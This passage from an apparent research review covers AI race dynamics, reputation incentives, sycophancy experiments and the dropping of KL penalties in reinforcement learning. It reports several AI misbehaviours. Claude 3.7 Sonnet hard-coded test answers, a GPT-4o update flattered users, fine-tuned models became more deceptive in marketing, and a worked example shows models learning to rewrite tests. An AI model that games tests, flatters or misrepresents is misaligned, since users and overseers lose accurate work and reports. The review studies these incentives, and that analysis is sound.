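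But high risk doesn't stop every race. If the firms start far above the safety level, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the risk and agree on the safety level. A firm that believed the disaster rate was 0.4 would race, even if the true rate were well above 1.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder because a firm can break the agreement before anyone notices. Suppose rivals see a new model only when it goes on sale, six months after its development. If safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Its rival can start racing once it finds out, but may never catch up. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is impossible at low risk whatever the delay, survives at intermediate risk only if the delay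 is short enough, and can survive any delay at high enough risk. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only encourages a team to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, so a firm that speeds up expects its rival to do the same. Real developers are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms because they release models repeatedly and watch each other's releases, although much of their progress stays internal for months.

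### Automation that costs rivals their customers

Competing firms can harm one another even when no disaster occurs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a model in which firms replace workers with AI and the workers who lose their jobs buy less from all the firms.

Suppose a sector has seven firms, and a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it. A firm that automates the task saves $70. The displaced worker loses $100 in wages and recovers $30 from a new job or benefits, a net loss of $70. If workers spend half their income on what the sector sells, its sales fall by $35. The firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automated loses $5 in sales and its six rivals lose $30 between them.

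Each additional task is harder to hand over to AI. A firm continues until the next task would cost $65 to integrate, which is the $70 saving minus its own $5 loss. The seven firms' total profit would be highest if they all stopped at $35, which is the saving minus their combined $35 loss. If integration costs rise steadily, the firms automate nearly twice as many tasks as would maximize their total profit, and the ratio approaches two as the number of firms grows. A monopolist would bear the whole loss itself, so it would stop at an integration cost of $35.

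A firm can't protect itself by automating less, because it would still lose sales when other firms lay off workers, and it would give up its own savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that both owners and workers end up worse off than if the firms had cooperated. Of the policies they compare, only a tax on each automated task fully closes the gap between the competitive and cooperative outcomes. In the example, the tax would be $30, equal to the loss that falls on rivals.

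The size of the effect depends on how much workers spend in the sector that lays them off. Employees of a payment company spend far less than half their income on transfers. If they spent 2%, automating the task would reduce the sector's sales by only $1.40, and the firms would automate almost exactly the right amount. The argument therefore applies better to automation across the whole economy than to automation in one industry. The effect would reverse if displaced workers found better-paid jobs, because automation would then increase rivals' sales and competing firms would automate too little.

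### Reputation as a reason to keep the check

A firm that cuts quality may also lose its own customers. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) ask when this threat is enough to make a firm keep its promises, even if no court enforces them. Buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but they find out afterward and tell each other. A firm that secretly cuts quality saves money at first, then loses everyone who was paying for the better product. A firm therefore keeps quality high only if the present value of the future profits from its good reputation is greater than the one-time gain from cheating.

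Suppose the payment company promises that a person reviews every transfer, and each review costs $2. If it stops the reviews without telling anyone, it saves $2 per transfer until its customers find out and leave. Let m be its profit per reviewed transfer, r its monthly discount rate and n the number of months before customers find out. With a steady number of transfers, the company keeps the reviews if

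m > $2 × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

This applies a formula from *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) to the company's choice. The table shows the profit the company needs per transfer.

| Time until customers find out | Profit needed at a 1% monthly discount rate | Profit needed at a 6% monthly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.02 | $0.12 |
| 1 year | $0.25 | $2.02 |
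| 2 years | $0.54 | $6.10 |

A company that earns $0.30 per transfer and discounts at 1% keeps its reviewers if customers would find out within a year, but not if they would take two years. If price competition reduces its profit to one cent, it drops the reviewers even when customers would find out within a month. The 6% column could describe a company that expects a rival's better product to take its market soon. It has less future business to protect, so it needs a much larger profit today to stay honest.

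Klein and Leffler show that firms always cut quality at the perfectly competitive price, because that price leaves them no profit from staying honest. Customers who understand this won't pay extra for a promised review, so no firm offers one. Price competition can therefore weaken the restraint that reputation provides, even though competition also lets customers switch to another firm. A firm has more to lose if it has invested in things it couldn't resell, such as an expensive brand. Klein and Leffler see advertising partly as a way to show customers how much a firm has at stake.

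Rare failures are hard for customers to notice. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 transfers goes wrong without review, compared with one in 5,000 with review. A customer who makes ten transfers a month would see an error about once every eight years without review and once every 42 years with it, so few customers could tell the difference from their own experience. A company that handles 100,000 transfers a month would make about 100 errors a month without review instead of 20, which customers might notice if they compared their experiences or a newspaper counted the complaints.

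Shapiro makes a similar point about safety features, which buyers may be unable to judge even after purchase. If customers have only a 1% chance each month of noticing the missing reviews, the company needs a profit of $2 per transfer at the 1% discount rate, instead of two cents. A legal minimum standard reduces the profit needed, because a cheating firm can't cut quality as far. If the law required an automated check costing 50 cents, the company would save only $1.50 by dropping its reviewers, and the profit it needs would fall by a quarter.

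Customers also have to know which company to blame. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers can't identify the producer, the loss of future sales falls on the whole industry. This could easily happen with AI agents, because the developer and the seller are often different companies.

### From speed to regularization and human checks

The race models and the reputation model describe different harms, so both can be right about the same firm. A lab may protect its customers from wrong transfers because they would otherwise leave, yet still add to a shared danger that no customer will blame it for before it is too late. Klein and Leffler's mechanism does not protect people who never buy from the firm.

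These results need care when applied to the strength of optimization. The models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh are about the speed of development, which a firm can change without changing its KL penalty. The score in Armstrong and colleagues' model is a closer match, because a KL penalty lowers a developer's proxy score much as precautions lower the score in the model. If buyers choose by test scores, weakening the penalty is like skipping a precaution. But when too much optimization makes the product worse to use, a developer that weakens the penalty may lose customers.

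The race models apply only partly to human checks. A check takes time, so a rival can make it more expensive to keep. Unlike the catastrophe in Gan's model, though, a wrong transfer doesn't end every competitor's business, so there is no reason to assume that the firm ignores two-thirds of the harm. The layoff model covers reviewers if they are among the workers a firm replaces, but it leaves out the harm from mistakes they would have caught. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Bastani and Cachon, who find that paying people to oversee AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable.

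A lab that followed Gan's common rule exactly, using 0.06% of its compute for research, could still sell coding agents that run every command without approval, and the hazard in Gan's model would not change.

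## Experiments on rivalry and on what customers reward

The race models assume that players work out what is best for them and act on it, but real people may not. Experimenters can test this by having people race for money. They can also test what customers choose, which determines whether a firm gains anything by training a model harder toward a proxy.

### People racing for a prize

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, put them in pairs and told them that each represented a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won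 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe also earns more points in each round. Two Safe players earn 1 point each, while two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end of the race, the winner (or both players in a tie) may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in it. The loser faces no setback. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30% chance of losing everything.

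These rules give the following expected earnings for a player in a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe move, rival always Safe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 |

A single Unsafe move is tempting at every level of risk, because a half-step lead is enough to win. But against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who always chooses Unsafe does better than one who always chooses Safe only when the maximum risk is low.

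Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels. At the 90% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe that often has about a 50% chance of losing everything.

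The 10% group was run after the first results had differed from what the model predicted. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that people do respond to risk when the difference is large enough. But the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the players in the 10% group were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between the risk groups are not statistically significant.

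After their main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. Their odds of choosing it were then 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% to 70% of the time. The effect is smaller in the preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

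The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After their own Unsafe move, however, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Both patterns are exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the regressions don't show what caused a player's next move.

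The experiment also can't show whether rivalry makes people take more risks, because every player had a rival and no group played alone for comparison. Some players may have chosen Unsafe only because it paid more in each round. The risk also fell entirely on the player who took it, whereas the firms in the race models endanger others too.

The experiment offers some support for the idea that firms respond to each other's behavior, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If one firm's shortcut makes other firms more likely to take shortcuts, one firm's visible restraint may also encourage others to show restraint.

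### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the models differed far more from each other than the human risk groups did:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
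| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, a much sharper response to risk than people showed. An evolutionary model of the game, in which players copy whatever earns more, also predicts a sharp response. With strong copying, it predicts 99% Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. The human results were very different from this, and a version with much weaker copying and more random behavior fits them better.

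Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the models' prompt, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way. Among the human players, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to Unsafe play. A company that let an AI agent make such decisions might therefore set the agent's level of caution with a single sentence, and could change that sentence when a rival pulled ahead.

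Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts less caution as more teams join a race. Pham and colleagues tried races with three, four and five players and found no steady rise in unsafe choices. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs in each round, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of players.

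It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models compared with humans above may do better, but a sensible-looking choice is weak evidence that a model has weighed the risk. Pham and colleagues call all their findings exploratory.

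### Training a model to win over an audience

In these races, the experimenters set the payoffs so that choosing Unsafe was advantageous. El and Zou (2025) asked in *Moloch's Bargain* whether training a model to win customers makes it less honest even if nobody rewards dishonesty directly.

El and Zou started with descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon. A language model wrote two sales pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. The customers were copies of GPT-4o-mini, each with a different personality in its prompt. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' reasons. They repeated this with campaign statements based on candidates' biographies and social media posts based on news articles. They had GPT-4o compare each message with its source and flag false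 or harmful content.

El and Zou's headline result is a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first number means that customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's in 56.3% of comparisons, when an even split would be 50%. The second is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. They also come from different training runs. The table shows the gain and the harm for the same run:

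| Task | Model and training signal | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, choices only | 56.3% | Misrepresentation: 2.28% to 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, choices and reasons | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | Misrepresentation: 0.91% to 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama, choices and reasons | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.08% to 6.41% |
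| Elections | Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | Disinformation: 5.70% to 6.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, choices and reasons | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, choices and reasons | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.78% to 5.53% |

The election headline has the same problem, because it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric. The social media headline, by contrast, describes a single run, in which Qwen gained 7.5 points in engagement while disinformation rose by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behavior by 16.3%.

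Harm increased in most of the runs, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But the link between winning and lying is weaker than the headlines imply. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half, although customers liked its pitches no better than before. On social media, Llama became more popular and spread less disinformation. Training a model on its own messages might also make it less accurate, regardless of which ones the audience picks. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate this effect from the effect of the audience's choices.

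A seller would still have reason to do this training. Suppose two sellers with different products compete for 1,000 customers and earn $10 per sale. If one trains its model as in the second row, it sells about 559 units instead of 500 and earns an extra $590. It also produces about three more misleading pitches, but refunds, complaints and fines would cancel the gain only if they cost the seller more than $180 for each of those pitches. If the other seller trains its model too, sales return to 500 each, but the additional misleading pitches remain.

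A firm could limit the damage with stronger regularization. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty reduces misalignment from fine-tuning but also lowers performance.

### What simulated buyers leave out

The simulated customers predicted real people's first impressions well. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, and the people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

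However, neither group bought anything. In one example, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. A real buyer who received a hard plastic case could return it, write a bad review and avoid the seller in future. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not check the claim or learn that it was false. The experiment ends before reputation, as Klein and Leffler describe it, could restrain the seller.

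Simulated audiences can show which messages attract people, but not whether those people come back or how often a regulator or competitor would notice a false claim. These gaps matter less for voters and news readers, because someone who believes a false death toll in a social media post may never learn the true one.

### Assistants that agree with their users

Sycophancy gives customers something they enjoy right away. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common it is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, 11 language models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

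They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read an AI response that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds.

In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic responses 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher. But they also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. In the live conversations, their willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower.

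These numbers probably overstate the advantage sycophancy would have in the market. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues told the other model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Few companies would sell an assistant that did this, and participants may have been avoiding a harsh critic as much as choosing a flatterer. People who say they would return also may not do so.

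In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three assistants built on the same model. The sycophantic assistant agreed with the user, another presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the third challenged the user's views. The assistants had no descriptive labels and appeared in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

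People who chose the sycophantic assistant often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective. This is only weak evidence that people mistake agreement for good advice. It better supports the idea that many of them want something other than advice.

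Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people tire of constant agreement in a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom talked to one of the three kinds of assistant in 12 sessions. Throughout the study, people found the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the other two, and they felt more understood by it as time went on. Its users also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had used the neutral assistant (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). About as many people dropped out with each kind of assistant, but the researchers paid them to finish, so this is weak evidence of whether customers would keep a subscription.

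These results make user ratings a risky proxy. A company that trained harder on them would probably get a more agreeable assistant, and its satisfaction scores would rise. But 45.4% of people chose one of the other two assistants, so a company selling a less flattering one could still find plenty of customers.

### How customers reacted to released models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users so heavily that many of them posted examples online to mock it or warn others. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers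 had thought the model seemed slightly off.

The early users' reaction fits the experiments, but at first sight the backlash doesn't. Perhaps people enjoy agreement in a single conversation but become suspicious when they see the same praise given to everyone, even for terrible ideas. Bad publicity may also have mattered more to OpenAI than lost subscriptions. Either way, reputational pressure worked quickly here because the flattery was so easy to see.

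In August 2025, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many users protested that they had lost a warmer, more supportive assistant. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The restored model was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and some people missed GPT-4o's writing style or had built their work around it. The protest therefore shows that some customers will object to losing a model they like, but not that all of them wanted sycophancy.

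Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. Programmers complained about this. Unlike flattery, it doesn't please customers, because code that works only for the tested inputs fails on others.

Anthropic's next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, did this less. Their May 2025 system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) gave average reductions in such hard-coding of 67% and 69% compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic also mentioned the improvement in its launch announcement, which suggests that it expected customers to care. But these are the company's own tests, and they don't show how many customers it had lost because of the problem. Anthropic also had its own reasons to fix the problem, since its engineers use the models to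 write code.

### Whether customers punish the gaming they can detect

These episodes suggest that customers punish gaming they can detect and reward gaming that pleases them. The complaints about Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit the first part, and the preference for invented product details fits the second, because customers couldn't tell that the details were false. Sycophancy is a better test because people can notice it and still enjoy it.

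Some people don't notice sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Others test for it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from July to December 2025. Users described asking several chatbots the same question, rewording a question to see whether the answer changed, or pretending to be someone else. One person with a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all.

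Some users who noticed the flattery complained or lost trust, while others wrote prompts asking for a more critical assistant and kept using the product. People who were isolated or dealing with trauma often deliberately sought affirming answers. Noshin and colleagues searched for words related to flattery, so their sample is better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each one is.

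Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment also suggests that detecting flattery is not enough to make customers leave. People who tried all three assistants could compare them directly, and most still chose the one that agreed with them. But flattery can put people off when it is too obvious. Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment in which sycophancy reduced trust in a very friendly assistant because users found it inauthentic.

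The evidence better fits a narrower version of the hypothesis, that customers punish gaming when they notice that it harms something they care about. A programmer notices when the code breaks. Someone who wants comfort may notice flattery but feel unharmed by it, while a startup founder who wants criticism objects to flattery because bad advice could ruin the business.

Customers also misjudge which models flatter them. One Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' study remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and thought the versions after May had become too agreeable, although OpenAI had withdrawn its most notorious update at the end of April. Others took a routine offer of further help at the end of an answer as a sign of sycophancy. A developer that responds to such complaints might remove the gushing first sentence and the closing offer but leave the model just as ready to agree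 with a bad plan.

How soon a customer discovers the harm should also matter, as it does in Klein and Leffler's account of reputation. Bad code may fail within hours, and a buyer can inspect a watch case when it arrives, but someone who follows bad advice about a friendship may never find out what better advice would have done. Competition for customers is therefore likely to restrain test-gaming in coding agents more than sycophancy in personal advice.

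A more direct experiment would tell people which assistant tends to agree with them, charge them for the one they choose, and follow their subscriptions for several months. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, and Ibrahim and colleagues propose testing whether warnings or clearer information would have this effect. Even customers who knew an assistant was sycophantic might not consider the harm to other people. If it sides with a user in a conflict with a friend, the friend may never get an apology and has no say in whether the user keeps the assistant.

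## Published training recipes and the loosening of regularization

Much of the pressure on a model to optimize a proxy comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Some developers publish their recipes for this stage, including whether they used a KL penalty, and many of them dropped the penalty in 2025.

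### How the penalty limits gaming

With a KL penalty, the developer trains the model to maximize

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The reward is the model's score on the proxy. The KL divergence is zero if the model gives every answer with the same probability as the reference model, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. Beta (β) sets the price of this movement. If training continued until no change could improve the total, each answer would have the probability

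reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a coding model can either solve a problem honestly or rewrite the tests. The reference model rewrites the tests 1% of the time, and doing so earns 0.5 more reward than an honest solution. The odds of rewriting the tests start at 1 to 99, and the formula multiplies them by exp(0.5/β).

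| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the gamed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | about 22,000 | 99.6% |

A developer who loosened the penalty gradually might notice little at first. Cutting β from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the share of gamed answers by about eight percentage points, but cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it by 49. With no penalty, the model would eventually give the gamed answer every time.

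The developer can also fix the reward by protecting the tests. If rewriting them earns no extra reward, the odds stay at 1 to 99 for any β.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained language models against a learned proxy and used a larger reward model to stand in for human judgment. As the models moved away from their starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the larger model's score rose and then fell. A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. This suggests that dropping the penalty matters more the longer a developer trains. Since then, many developers have replaced learned proxies with programs that check the model's answers, and have trained for longer.

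### Recipes without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a report by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes one of the best-known recipes. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available language model, on about 17,000 math problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer scored 1 if its final result was correct and −1 if it was wrong. Training then raised the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average.

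This method builds on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which normally includes a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. The ByteDance team removed the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length can move far from that point, so the restriction is "not necessary."

They also based the reward on a check of the final answer instead of a learned reward model, which is more prone to reward hacking. They had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check with few errors. In the coding example, this is like removing the penalty for moving toward the gamed answer while also trying to keep that answer from earning a reward.

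The trained model scored 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. DeepSeek's comparable model had scored 47% after twice as many training steps. The team added five other changes one at a time, which together raised the score from 30% to 50%, but *DAPO* doesn't report how removing the penalty affected the score. The result shows that a developer can train a strong math model without the penalty, but not that removing it helps.

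The recipe still has one limit, called clipping, on how much each round of training can change the probability of a token (a word or part of one). The usual setting lets a token with a probability of 1% rise to about 1.2% in one round. The team also loosened this limit, raising the figure to 1.28% so that the model would keep trying unusual continuations. Clipping compares the model with its own recent version instead of its starting point, so it slows the change without capping the total. At 28% per round, a token could go from 1% to 60% in about 17 rounds.

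*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists six more recipes that leave out the penalty: Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, Xiaomi's MiMo and Skywork-OR1. Two others, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, keep it and also report large improvements.

Two of the six teams tested the penalty directly. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that the penalty kept the model's answers from getting longer, which matters because longer answers often contain more checking and rethinking. The Skywork team found that it held a 7-billion-parameter model so close to the reference model that its AIME score stopped improving. These are better reasons to remove the penalty than the ByteDance team gave, though both findings concern scores on reasoning tasks.

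By October 2025, omitting the KL penalty had become a common starting point. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) began with a version of GRPO that left it out, "in line with large-scale training reports" from the AI companies Mistral and MiniMax. They compared six algorithmic choices, such as how to average the scores, none of which restored the penalty. A developer who copied their final recipe would therefore omit it without separately deciding to.

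### Evidence for keeping it

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) kept a small penalty (β = 0.0001) during a long training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour) on math, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They found that the penalty stabilized training and helped prevent the model from settling too early on a narrow set of answers.

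Liu and colleagues suggest that the case for removing the penalty often applies to base models, which have had no fine-tuning. Their own model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, so there was more worth preserving. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Skywork team found that the penalty hurt when they started from a larger model in the same family, also trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Differences in penalty size or tasks may explain the disagreement.

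NVIDIA's researchers also replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training when progress stalled or performance got worse. When they extended one run without this reset, its performance on programming problems dropped sharply.

Resetting the reference model makes the penalty much weaker over a long run. In the coding example with a β of 0.5, one complete stage of training raises the probability of the gamed answer from 1% to 2.7%. If the developer then makes the new model the reference, the next stage multiplies the odds by 2.7 again. After five such stages, the gamed answer has a probability of 60%, the same as after one complete stage with a β of 0.1. Real stages end before the model reaches the formula's solution, but the penalty still restrains only changes since the last reset. Readers therefore need to know how often a recipe resets the reference to judge how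 strongly its KL penalty restrains the model.

Two studies of small models that handle images and text more directly compared training with and without the penalty. Hong, Guo and colleagues (*APO*, 2025) trained one on math, science and chart problems. Batra, Tu and colleagues (*SpatialThinker*, 2025) trained another to judge the positions of objects in photographs.

| Study | Test | Score with the penalty | Score without it |
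|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | MathVista | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Hong and colleagues | MathVerse | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Batra and colleagues | CV-Bench, 2D questions | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| Batra and colleagues | CV-Bench, 3D questions | 76.3 | 72.5 |

In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the model without the penalty learned faster and reached higher math scores. Later in training its performance began to decline, while the model with the penalty kept improving. That model also did better on general tests outside the training goal, and its results were steadier. Hong and colleagues think the model without the penalty was forgetting what it had known.

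A developer who cared about one headline score would probably accept this trade-off, because dropping the penalty raises that score at first and the damage appears in abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, however, removing the penalty made the model worse at the task itself, so a developer who wanted the highest score would have kept the penalty. Both models have only about 3 billion parameters, and differences of a few points may not carry over to much larger models.

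A developer may not have to choose between keeping the full penalty and removing it. Hong and colleagues tried reducing the penalty only for correct answers, and reducing it more the more often the model got the problem wrong. If four of the model's eight attempts at a problem are correct, those four receive about 74% of the normal penalty. If only one is correct, it receives 29%. With this change alone, the model scored 66.1 on MathVista, higher than with either the full penalty or none. However, this kind of solution takes extra research to find, so removing the penalty is still much quicker.

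Problem difficulty matters in newer work too. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) sorted math problems by how often an untrained copy of the model solved them. On easy problems, which it solved 30% to 60% of the time, combining a KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers gave the best results. On hard problems, which it solved at most about 6% of the time, the same combination made training unstable, and removing both gave higher scores. The researchers also removed both for mixed sets of problems.

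Cheng and colleagues switched the penalty and the variety bonus on or off together in their final recipes, so the result doesn't show what the penalty alone does on hard problems. They suspect the variety bonus, which can make answers grow out of control, and say that a KL penalty can delay this kind of instability but is usually unnecessary if training is stable. Still, their finding suggests that regularization will probably be weakest when developers try to advance the state of the art, because they train on problems that their models can rarely solve, and the recipe leaves out the penalty on such problems.

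### Training longer

A developer can also optimize harder by using more computing power for reinforcement learning, whatever the size of the penalty. This use of computing power grew quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the computing power used for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4.

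Khatri and colleagues then tried to predict what additional computing power would achieve. They model the share of problems a system solves after C GPU-hours as

R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the amount of compute that delivers half of the possible gain and B sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, M is 10,000 and B is 1. It reaches 45% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 52.5% after 30,000 and 57% after 90,000. The last 60,000 hours add only 4.5 points, but a firm might pay for them if they put its model ahead of a rival's.

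With an 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. Such forecasts make spending on reinforcement learning less risky, which strengthens the incentive to do more of it. But the curve predicts performance on new problems of the same type, graded by the same kind of automatic checker, so it would keep rising if a model learned to fool the checker.

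A more recent paper, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), examines how to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, where a program can check every move. As the total budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning also grew, rising from 5% to 32% for their 20-million-parameter model. They also found that models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning, and saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on math.

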